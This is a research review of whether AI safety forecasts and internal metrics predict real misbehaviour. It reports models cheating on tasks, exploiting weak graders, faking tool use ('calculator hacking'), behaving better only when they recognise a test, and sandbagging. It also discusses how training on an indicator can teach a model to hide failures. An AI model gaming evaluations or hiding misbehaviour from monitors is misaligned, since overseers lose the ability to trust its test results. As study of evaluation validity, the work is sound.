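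$$r=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

For GPT-5.4, *s* is about 0.65 in base-10 logarithms. A forecast that is typically wrong by a factor of two has an *e* of 0.3, which gives a correlation of 0.91. The rates typically changed by about a factor of two between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the no-change forecast should do almost as well.

The paper and its appendices don't report a correlation for the no-change forecast, but they list the rates needed to calculate it. Across the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.87 for the no-change forecast and 0.88 for the simulation. Both forecasts have a median error of a factor of about 1.5. The published correlation of 0.91 also covers two earlier releases, so it isn't directly comparable, but a correlation of this size isn't evidence that the simulation adds predictive value beyond the previous figures.

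Correlating the predicted *change* with the actual change removes the advantage of knowing which categories are common. On the same data and scale, this correlation is 0.39, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.71 if the categories are independent. It rises to 0.73 when the calculator hacking category is excluded. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because both changes are calculated by subtracting the same measured GPT-5.2 rate, and any noise in that rate makes them look alike. The simulation seems to contain real information about change, but including calculator hacking hides most of it.

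The adversarial tests that OpenAI already used show the same pattern. These "Challenging Prompts" are real conversations that previously led models to misbehave. Across nine kinds of disallowed content, GPT-5.4's failure rates on these prompts have a rank correlation of about 0.78 with its failure rates in real use. Yet the tests correctly predicted only 7 of the 13 large changes.

### When the rates moved

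The simulation did better where rates changed a lot. For GPT-5.4, it came closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes matter most for a release decision. However, this split partly determines the result, because a no-change forecast is by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second. Nobody knows before release which categories will be in which group.

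A lab can choose which forecasts to act on only by what they predict. In eight categories, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.4's rate would differ from GPT-5.2's by a factor of at least 1.5, and it beat the no-change forecast in four of them. Comparing one simulation with another, which cancels errors common to both, was more successful at predicting the direction of change. Across the three releases, 12 such comparisons for disallowed content predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5, and 10 of them had the right direction. A lab could therefore use a simulated increase as a reason to investigate, without relying on the predicted rate.

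The simulation's advantage over adversarial prompts looks more solid but also has weaknesses. The simulation got the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes right, compared with 7 for the prompts, but only four of those changes came from the blind GPT-5.4 forecasts. Three of the prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer. On the other ten changes, the simulation got nine directions right and the prompts seven.

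The researchers converted failures on adversarial prompts into a forecast rate by fitting a line for each category through the results of just three earlier models. The simulation beat these forecasts in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they had corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes. Still, the adversarial prompts gave a poor forecast for non-violent crime. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers to 7.7% of the prompts in that category and GPT-5.4 to none. The fitted line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 in real use, but the actual rate was 11.4, hardly lower than GPT-5.2's.

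Adversarial prompts can also raise false alarms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the share of safe answers to prompts about hate fell from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 to 86.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations.

Tests built from real incidents may be more useful. OpenAI reports that, in its work on long-running agents, it turned observed failures into adversarial tests, and that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. But it rebuilt its monitoring at the same time, so it is hard to know how well the tests alone could have predicted this.

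### A 21-fold miss and a shared grader

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate of this behaviour would fall for GPT-5.4, but it more than tripled, to about 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The model and the mix of conversations were unchanged, so any gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation itself. Most of the largest errors came from this source. With a perfect simulated environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed a mismatch in how it generated the replies, but in the GPT-5.5 system card it still warns of sometimes significant biases.

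Tools are the hardest part to simulate, because an agent's next step depends on what a search or file read returns. The researchers used a language model to simulate tool responses for 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When this model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, a second model shown a real and a simulated session identified the real one only about half the time. The simulation was therefore realistic, but this doesn't show that forecasts based on it are accurate.

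The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour did better with calculator hacking. A retrospective test on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations showed that it would have found this behaviour before release. But this is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so it would probably miss the worst failures.

The same grader also supplied both the forecasts and the outcomes, so criterion contamination may have raised the correlation across categories. If the grader never notices a misbehaviour, its forecast and measured rates will both be zero, and the forecast will look perfect. OpenAI had validated its graders before, but their mistakes can't be detected from the forecasting study. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI says it suspects that removing personal details from conversations leads to false positives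 for fabricated facts, the most common misbehaviour in the GPT-5.4 data.

For a typical category, the researchers also found that rates varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, so a single rate makes the outcome look more stable than it is. Changes to the model's instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. The rates exclude business customers, outside software that uses the model, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results apply only to part of ChatGPT's traffic.

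### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They used WildChat, a collection of conversations people had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misalignment with those in real use.

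The pooled correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Ranking the five models within each category gave an average rank correlation of 0.57 over 18 categories (permutation test, *p* = 0.00002). This within-category result is better evidence than the pooled correlation that the method can tell models apart, though all five models came from one developer. In the OpenAI paper, which used three models, using WildChat conversations identified the better of two models 64% of the time. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

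WildChat contains mostly short chats, and forecasts for the six categories most relevant to agents had errors about 37 times larger than those for the other categories. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error on the misalignment categories only from 3.6 times to 4.0 times, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

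Sheahan and Carroll also compared their ranking of 11 models from several developers with the ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests for deception and other serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. The researchers suggest that both methods may largely reflect ordinary quality, such as following instructions and not making things up. Newer models also tended to do better on both. This correlation is between two indicators, so it can't show that either predicts a serious failure.

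*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* tested whether 11 models' answers to questionnaires about themselves predicted their behaviour on four tasks. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, questions about the specific behaviour predicted what a model did about as well as such questions do for people. When they were in separate conversations, the answers predicted only behaviours that depend on something other than the immediate prompt. Giving the models a fixed persona made their answers more stable but did not make their behaviour match those answers.

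### When a model recognises the test

An evaluation can also fail to predict later behaviour because the model realises it is being tested. Suppose model A breaks a rule in 10% of sessions, both in tests and in real use. Model B breaks it in 20% of real sessions, but it recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. B therefore breaks the rule in only 4% of tests and looks safer than A. Differences in how often models recognise tests, and in how they react, weaken the correlation between test results and real behaviour. If every model recognised tests equally often and reacted in the same way, the measured rates would be wrong but the ranking would still be right.

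OpenAI measured how recognisable its tests are by asking GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use, and by checking how often the model's reasoning mentioned oversight while it worked:

| Source | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |
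| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29% |

Often an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py was enough for the classifier to identify a test. Recognising a test when asked also differs from thinking about it unprompted. GPT-5.2's reasoning never mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 8 of the 15 sets of scheming tests, but did so 44% of the time in one large set.

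The simulation closely matched real conversations, which is reassuring but doesn't explain why it predicted better than adversarial prompts. Those prompts also come from real conversations, so models have little reason to treat them as tests. OpenAI did not compare its forecasts' accuracy with that of the invented tests that models recognise almost every time.

Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in long agent tasks where the agent runs into a warning or restriction. All six did *worse* in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correctly describing what the test measured raised the success rate substantially, and an incorrect description lowered it. The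 gap between test and real behaviour was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. With only six models, that pattern is weak evidence, but the experiment shows that a model's beliefs about a test's purpose can change the result.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, a newer Anthropic model, a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, adding the same sentence reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The sentence hints at what the benchmark measures, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result.

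Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, on a benchmark of honesty. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that the two models lie and exploit weak graders about equally often. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the finding holds up, the threefold difference on the benchmark largely disappears outside it.

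Researchers can also suppress a model's awareness of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, so its ordinary test score was probably too optimistic. Tests of dangerous abilities have a related problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls sandbagging. In experiments, models have performed below their real ability when tested, so a low score may not mean that the model lacks the ability.

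Developers often report how common test awareness is without reporting how it affects the score. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this criticism of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. A lab needs to know both the direction and the size of the effect to correct a forecast. OpenAI has started to track the difference between its agents' behaviour in safety tests and in comparable real use, which would provide both.

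## Have measurements of a model's internals predicted failure?

Behavioural tests only cover situations that somebody has thought to set up. Measuring a model's internals might reveal a weakness before anyone finds an input that exposes it. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, because researchers can train hundreds of them with little compute and count their errors exactly. These studies are about predicting wrong labels rather than deception or sabotage, so their coefficients don't carry over to a safety indicator. But the researchers ran into most of the problems a safety lab would face.

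### Forty measures and ten thousand networks

A network generalises if it does well on data it was not trained on. Theorists have proposed many measures meant to predict this. One is flatness, or how little the network's error rises after small changes to its weights. Most papers proposing such measures tested them on only a few networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested over 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks, a standard design for images. They systematically varied common training settings across the networks. Some measures looked promising as predictors of generalisation, while others surprisingly failed.

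Jiang and colleagues ranked the measures by statistics averaged over many settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) argues that such averages can hide serious failures, and proposes a worst-case test. For two networks *w* and *w*′, the test checks whether the measure *C* and the generalisation error *E* change in the same direction. The sign-error is how often they don't, within one environment *e*, such as a group of networks that share a dataset and differ only in learning rate:

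$$\text{SE}(C,e)=P\big[\operatorname{sign}(C(w')-C(w))\neq\operatorname{sign}(E(w')-E(w))\big],\qquad \text{robust SE}(C)=\max_e\,\text{SE}(C,e)$$

Suppose a measure gets 90% of comparisons right in nine environments and none right in the tenth. Its average accuracy is 81%, but a lab working in the tenth environment would do better by guessing at random. Because of that environment, the measure's robust sign-error is 1, the worst possible value.

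The study applied this test to 24 measures, with 1.6 million ranking evaluations in total. Every measure *always* predicted the wrong direction in at least one environment. Judging a measure by its worst environment is harsh, since a measure can fail by chance where there are few comparisons, so the study also looked at the best 90% of environments. By this standard, some measures were quite robust on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but none was robust across both SVHN and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. *Position* (2025) still argues, in its subtitle, that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

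An average can also hide a failure in a small study. In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan (2026) trained a detector to flag an image classifier's mistakes from its activations. The AUROC averaged 79.0% over three training runs, but the individual runs scored 50.0% (no better than chance), 90.9% and 96.2%. A lab that trains such a detector once can't know whether it works until it tests that particular detector on known failures.

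The theory behind Arunan's detector has weaker support than the detector's best scores suggest. Arunan expected activations to change more sharply between layers when the classifier is about to fail. Over 10,000 images, the difference was statistically significant (*p* < 0.001) but tiny, at 0.16 standard deviations. If the data are normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55. In the run that scored 90.9%, removing the component based on this idea raised the score to 95.8%. Arunan warns, however, that the two versions trained for different lengths of time.

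### Comparing circuits across domains

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, report one of the highest correlations for an internal measurement. "OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning data that differ systematically from a model's training data. They reason that a network which recognises a dog the same way in photos and paintings will probably also recognise one in a sketch, even if it was not trained on any sketches.

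The main test uses PACS, a dataset of seven kinds of object shown as photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each of these styles is a domain. A network trains on three domains, and the criterion is its accuracy on the fourth. The Circuit Alignment Score uses only the training domains, and the calculation has four steps:

1. For each class of object in each domain, switch off the network's units one at a time and record how much the output for the correct class changes. Keep the 30 units per layer with the largest effects.
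2. Switch off each of these units again and record how much the kept units in the next layer change. The units and the links between them form a circuit.
3. Rate the similarity of two circuits from 0 to 1 by counting the small tree-shaped patterns they share.
4. Subtract the average similarity between circuits for different classes from the average similarity between circuits for the same class.

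If $s_{kl}$ is the similarity between the circuit for class *k* in one domain and the circuit for class *l* in another, and there are *c* classes, the score is

$$\text{CAS}=\frac{\sum_k s_{kk}}{c}-\frac{\sum_{k\neq l}s_{kl}}{c^2-c}$$

If the circuits for each class, such as dogs, have a similarity of 0.8 across domains, and circuits for different classes have a similarity of 0.3, the score is 0.5. The researchers average this score over all pairs of training domains.

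Across 48 networks, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the unseen domain. Three older methods, which compare activations rather than circuits, reached 0.58, 0.23 and 0.14. But the baseline that matters most is ordinary accuracy on held-back images from the training domains, which any developer already has:

| Dataset | Circuit Alignment Score | Accuracy on training domains |
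|---|---|---|
| PACS (7 classes) | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Office-Home (65 classes) | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| DomainNet (345 classes) | 0.79 | 0.62 |

The circuit score outperforms ordinary accuracy on all three datasets, though the practical gain can be small. Suppose a developer wants the network best at cartoons and can test only a few. The best network was among the top five by circuit score and the top seven by ordinary accuracy, so using the circuit score would have saved two tests.

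The measurement seems fairly reliable. Circuits from different samples of the same PACS domain differed by 0.096 on average, compared with 0.501 for circuits from different domains.

#### What data the score needs

In the abstract, the researchers ask whether a network's weights alone can predict how it will generalise. Their score does not need images from the new domain, but step 1 requires images sorted by their correct labels, and step 4 requires at least two domains. When the researchers used only one, the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52. To adapt the method to language models, a lab would first have to decide what counts as a class and a domain, and then collect labelled examples of each.

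The method also requires choosing how many units to keep per layer. Banerjee and colleagues kept 30 on PACS, 60 on Office-Home and 164 on DomainNet. Of the numbers they tried, these gave the highest correlation with accuracy on the unseen domain. They also give an independent reason for the choice, that a circuit's own accuracy levels off at about these sizes. Still, a lab facing a new domain can't know in advance which number will give the highest correlation. Keeping 30 units, as on PACS, would have given a correlation of 0.78 on Office-Home and between 0.65 and 0.70 on DomainNet. Both are still higher than the correlations for ordinary accuracy, but on DomainNet most of the advantage is gone.

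#### Forty-eight networks from a grid

The 48 networks combine four architectures, four training objectives and three kinds of regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting), so they are not independent cases. If they were, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.88 would run from 0.79 to 0.93. Counting the three networks that share an architecture and objective as one case leaves 16 cases and widens the interval to between 0.68 and 0.96.

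Networks trained with the same objective also cluster together. Those trained in the standard way tend to have low scores and low accuracy, while those trained with IRM, an objective that encourages a network to rely on features that work in every domain, tend to have high scores and high accuracy. Some of the correlation may therefore come from differences between training objectives, and a developer already knows which objective was used.

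The reported correlations are just as high within groups, at 0.89 to 0.96 across networks with the same objective and 0.91 to 0.95 across networks with the same architecture. So neither factor alone explains the result. But fixing both leaves only three networks, which is far too few for a correlation, and a lab choosing between versions of one model would be comparing networks that share both. The score may also be less precise among networks this similar. On DomainNet's quick line drawings, IRM networks with similar scores differed in accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

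#### The assumption behind the theorem

Banerjee and colleagues call their method a "provably consistent predictor", but the proof covers only part of the path from score to accuracy. Suppose two networks' average scores over all possible domains differ by *m*, and the difference varies between domains with standard deviation σ. The proof shows that scores estimated from *M* randomly drawn domains put the networks in the wrong order with probability at most

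$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M\,m^2}$$

The "right order" here is the order of the average *scores*. To connect this order to accuracy, the researchers assume that a network that is more accurate than another across domains also has a higher average score. They say they have not proved this and offer the observed correlations as evidence. The theorem therefore can't independently support the 0.88 correlation, because its relevance to accuracy depends on that correlation.

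Taken literally, the assumption allows no exceptions. But if the data are roughly bell-shaped, a rank correlation of 0.88 means that about 15% of pairs are in the wrong order, or around 170 of the 1,128 pairs among 48 networks. Some of these errors could come from estimating the score on only three domains, and most involve networks with similar accuracy. The assumption may be a good approximation, but it is least reliable for choosing between two close candidates for release.

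The researchers do prove a related result, that a network with perfect accuracy in every domain must have similar circuits across domains. Even this proof requires that, for any two domains, some images could have come from either. When the researchers measured the overlap between photos and sketches, they found almost none.

### The shape of a network's representations

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) model their approach on medicine. Doctors linked cholesterol to heart disease before they understood the mechanism, and a marker for neural networks could likewise be useful before anyone can explain why it works.

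They look at the activations in the layer just before a network's output. Each image gives a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the images of one class form a cloud. A simple measure of how many directions the cloud fills is the participation ratio. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the cloud along its *i*-th main direction, the ratio is

$$D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

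A cloud that spreads equally in four directions has a *D* of 4. If 97% of the variance lies in one direction and 1% in each of the other three, *D* is 1.06. Chou and colleagues prefer a related measure, effective dimension, which gives more weight to the points that matter for separating the classes. They combine it with effective utility, which falls when training has squeezed the clouds more than separation requires. They hypothesise that a network with heavily squeezed clouds has specialised too much in its training classes.

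To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 using five main architectures and two optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the weights). For each pairing they tried four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a form of regularisation) and three random seeds. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its activations to recognise the 100 classes of another dataset, CIFAR-100. The criterion was this classifier's accuracy, which measures how reusable the network's features are for new classes.

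In every architecture, networks with higher effective dimension and utility did better on the new classes. The researchers computed the correlations separately for each architecture, so differences between architectures can't have produced them. Ordinary test accuracy was a weak and inconsistent predictor, partly by design, since all the networks had test accuracies between 88% and 95% and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. The comparison shows that geometry carries information that test accuracy misses, but not whether geometry improves on predictions made from the learning rate and weight decay. The developer chose those settings, and they could affect both the clouds and performance on the new classes.

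#### Old weights and new weights

The researchers then tested their finding on models that other people had trained, a kind of fresh test that most indicators never get. They used 20 architectures for which the software library PyTorch offers two sets of weights. The newer set always has higher accuracy on ImageNet, the large image collection used for training. For each architecture, they predicted that the set with both clearly higher effective dimension and clearly higher utility would do better on nine other datasets. They made no prediction when the two measures disagreed or the differences were too small.

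The paper reports that this rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%, while ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. (The text mentions verdicts on 15 architectures, but the published results list 14, and 14 × 9 = 126.) A predictor that is right 37% of the time is worse than a coin toss, which means that the *older* weights usually did better. That suggests a very simple competitor. The paper's table of results allows a count of how three rules did on the same 126 comparisons:

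| Rule | Right |
|---|---|
| Higher effective dimension and utility | 92 (73%) |
| Always choose the older weights | 85 (67%) |
| Higher ImageNet accuracy | 40 (32%), plus one tie |

The geometry rule chose the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures. Its whole advantage over always choosing them comes from the fourteenth, WideResNet, where choosing the newer weights was correct for eight of nine datasets. Nobody could have known beforehand that the older weights would do better, whereas the markers indicated this without any information about the nine datasets. But if the newer weights share similar changes in training, testing each architecture mostly repeats the same check of whether those changes make features less reusable.

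Eight of the 14 architectures belong to one family, RegNet, and the rule was right in 58 of their 72 comparisons (81%). For the three vision transformers, whose design is closest to that of today's language models, it was right in only 12 of 27 (44%). Other markers and pairs of markers, including the simple participation ratio, scored between 62% and 76%, so the evidence supports measuring geometry in some form, rather than these two measures in particular.

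#### When ordinary accuracy predicts better

The markers did not predict every kind of failure. Chou and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on damaged versions of the same pictures, with changes such as added noise, fog or altered brightness. The classes stayed the same, so the networks could label these images directly. In these tests, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not in every case, and the geometric patterns varied with the kind of damage.

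A developer who expects new classes should therefore look at geometry, while one who expects blurry images should look at test accuracy. A safety lab often doesn't know which kind of change is coming, so it would have to validate an internal marker separately for each kind it can foresee, such as new tools, new languages or users trying to cause harm.

### Running the metric on an untrained network

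Chou and colleagues point out that untrained networks also have high effective dimension, although they generalise very badly. Effective dimension is therefore a meaningful marker only among networks that have already learned the task about equally well. A lab could otherwise get a reassuring reading from a half-trained model that had learned very little.

Untrained networks are useful for checking other internal measurements too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested a huge number of locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper argues that many methods for studying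 neural networks similarly produce plausible findings even when the network's weights are random.

In one of its experiments, researchers trained probes to tell from the activations of BERT, an older language model, whether a film review was positive. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing. The researchers then gave 100 copies of the model new random weights and trained probes on those. No layer of the real model was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers showed a clear upward trend. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

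A probe can perform well on a random network because the information is already in the input. Each word gets its own vector, even if that vector is random, and the word "terrible" is a strong clue to a bad review. The same could happen with a probe for deception. If it is 80% accurate on a trained model and 78% accurate on a randomised copy, it is mostly picking up the words in the transcript. It might still forecast misbehaviour, but a simple text classifier could probably do so equally well without access to the model's internals.

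The test is easy to compute. Let $T$ be the result on the real network, such as a probe's accuracy, and let $T_1,\dots,T_B$ be the results on *B* randomised copies. Then

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05, and with 100 copies it is about 0.01. The same limit applies to tests that shuffle data. Banerjee and colleagues used ten permutations, so by this formula none of their *p*-values could be lower than 0.09. A correlation of 0.88 hardly needs such a test, but a weaker correlation would.

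Randomising different parts of a copy tests different things. In a third experiment, researchers used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produced in a small language model, Pythia-160M. They kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers that process them. Probes explained about 45% of the variance in location from the word vectors alone and about 38% after the randomised layers. After the trained layers, they explained slightly more than they had from the word vectors. So the model builds up some geographical information as it processes a name, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

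To adapt the check for a metric that compares whole networks, a lab could randomise the weights of all 48 networks in a study like Banerjee and colleagues', recompute the scores, and correlate them with the accuracy of the *trained* versions. Randomising the weights doesn't change the architecture, so if much of the correlation survived, the metric would be responding to the architecture rather than to anything the networks had learned. Passing the check shows that a metric depends on the result of training, but not that it predicts failure.

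### How the metrics compare

The ratings below are for the evidence for each metric as a forecast, not the quality of the research. "Level" refers to whether the correlation uses the unit that a decision would require, and "fresh data" to whether the metric was tested on cases not used to design or tune it.

| Metric | Sample | Level | Confounders | Baselines | Fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
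| Generalisation measures | Strong: over 10,000 networks | Strong: separate results for each environment | Fair: training settings varied systematically | Fair: dozens of measures compared with each other | Weak: none robust on both datasets |
| Circuit Alignment Score | Weak: 48 networks from a grid of 16 combinations | Fair: holds within an objective or an architecture, untested within both | Weak: training objective may drive score and accuracy | Strong: beats accuracy on training domains | Weak: best settings differ by dataset |
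| Geometry markers | Fair: large sweep, but only 14 architectures in the second test | Strong: compares versions of one architecture | Weak: training settings may drive both | Weak: 92 right, against 85 for always choosing older weights | Strong: tested on models trained by others |
| Arunan's detector | Weak: three training runs | Strong: single images | Weak: no control for image difficulty | Weak: most rivals barely beat guessing | Weak: training and test failures both come from the validation set |

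## Does the correlation hold after training or deployment changes?

Suppose the lab's score has passed every check so far, and the lab begins to hold back any model that scores above 30. The teams building the models want to release them, so they add training examples much like the test scenarios, and their next model scores 10. If the model learned to follow rules in general, it will also misbehave less in real use. But if it only learned how to act in scenarios of that kind, it will misbehave as often as before, and the forecast from the line fitted to the first 20 models will be much too low.

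Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Ecosystem*, a textbook chapter on how people use and abuse AI benchmarks, illustrates it by treating a model's score as the sum of its true quality, gaming and noise. If these are independent, with standard deviations $\sigma_u$, $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_e$, the correlation between score and quality is

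$$r=\frac{\sigma_u}{\sqrt{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_g^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

With $\sigma_u$ = 1 and $\sigma_e$ = 0.5, the correlation is 0.89 without gaming. It falls to 0.67 if gaming varies as much as quality, and to 0.44 if gaming varies twice as much. It can turn negative if developers game most for their worst models. For example, the correlation is −0.71 if gaming adds 1.5 points for every point of quality a model lacks.

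### Selecting and training

Selecting models by an indicator usually harms its reliability less than training on it does. Suppose a lab trains 100 candidates similarly and picks the one with the lowest score. If the data are bell-shaped and the score has a correlation of 0.7 with the misbehaviour rate, the chosen model's score will be about 2.5 standard deviations below average, but its misbehaviour rate will be only about 1.8 below. The original regression line already accounts for this difference, so its forecast for the chosen model is still right on average.

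That holds only if the line is also accurate at the extremes, where the lab has little data. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 behaves badly but recognises the test and gets a perfect score. A validation study of 20 models has a 2% chance of including at least one such candidate, while a pool of 5,000 has a 99% chance. A lab that picks the candidate with the best score in that pool will probably pick one that behaves badly.

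Training to improve an indicator's score produces models unlike any in the validation sample. Each update reinforces whatever improved the score, whether or not it also reduced the failure the indicator is meant to detect. If hiding that failure is easier to learn than avoiding it, training may well produce a model that hides it.

### Changes that nobody aimed at the indicator

Correlations also weaken without anyone trying to improve a score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes several forms of this drift. In one, covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but the model behaves as before on each kind of case. If a model breaks a rule in 1% of easy tasks and 6% of hard ones, and hard tasks grow from 20% to 50% of its work, its overall rate of rule-breaking rises from 2% to 3.5%. A lab that knows the new mix can correct its forecast by reweighting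 the old results.

In label shift, the base rate changes, and an alarm's precision changes with it. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the indicator and the outcome it predicts, for instance after a developer fine-tunes the model or rewrites its instructions. Reweighting old data can't correct for concept drift, so the lab has to collect new data from the changed system.

Ordinary drift can make an indicator read too high or too low. Training on an indicator pushes its readings towards "safe" whether or not the failure becomes less common, so most of the resulting errors make the model look safer than it is. To distinguish this effect from drift, a lab can keep a second indicator of the same failure that nobody trains on. If the first indicator improves a lot and the second hardly changes, the improvement is probably limited to the indicator used in training.

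### Drugs that fixed the indicator and killed the patients

Medicine has an example of this, although nobody was gaming the indicator. Heart attack survivors often have premature heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began enrolling patients in 1987, tested whether the drugs also prevent deaths.

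*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, by the trial's sponsor, describes the design. Patients had to have reduced pumping function and at least six premature beats an hour on a recording of 18 hours or more. In an open first phase, doctors gave them encainide, flecainide or moricizine to see whether a drug worked. Only patients who tolerated a drug, and whose premature beats fell by at least 80%, entered the main trial. They were then randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which they got.

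By 30 March 1989, 2,309 people had entered the first phase. The drugs had suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of them, or 75%, who then entered the main trial. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
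| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The investigators stopped this part of the trial. In the final count, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The trial continued with moricizine alone, but the investigators stopped that part early too, again because more patients were dying on the drug.

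Every patient who received a drug in the main trial had already shown a large improvement in the indicator, and the correlation between premature beats and death was real. A damaged heart might cause both, in which case suppressing the beats would not reduce the risk of death. That could explain why the drugs didn't help, but the extra deaths mean that the drugs also did harm. No study of untreated patients, however large or well controlled for confounders, could have revealed this, because the harm occurred only under treatment.

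### Prentice's conditions

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that replaces the outcome of interest in a trial. Surrogates are popular because they make trials shorter and cheaper. Between 17% and 78% of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*).

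In 1989, the year of the preliminary report, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition, which Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, place at the start of formal work on the subject. On his definition, a test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. Researchers usually check four conditions, which *Identification of surrogate endpoints in patients with locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* lists before applying them to a cancer:

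1. The treatment affects the true outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. The surrogate accounts for the treatment's full effect on the true outcome.

If *Z* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true outcome, the fourth condition is

$$P(T\mid S,Z)=P(T\mid S)$$

For a safety indicator, this means the same reading must imply the same failure rate before and after the lab intervenes. If sessions with a suspicion score of 20 contained a forbidden action 2% of the time before a round of training and 6% of the time afterwards, the indicator fails this condition. The arrhythmia drugs met the first three conditions but not the fourth.

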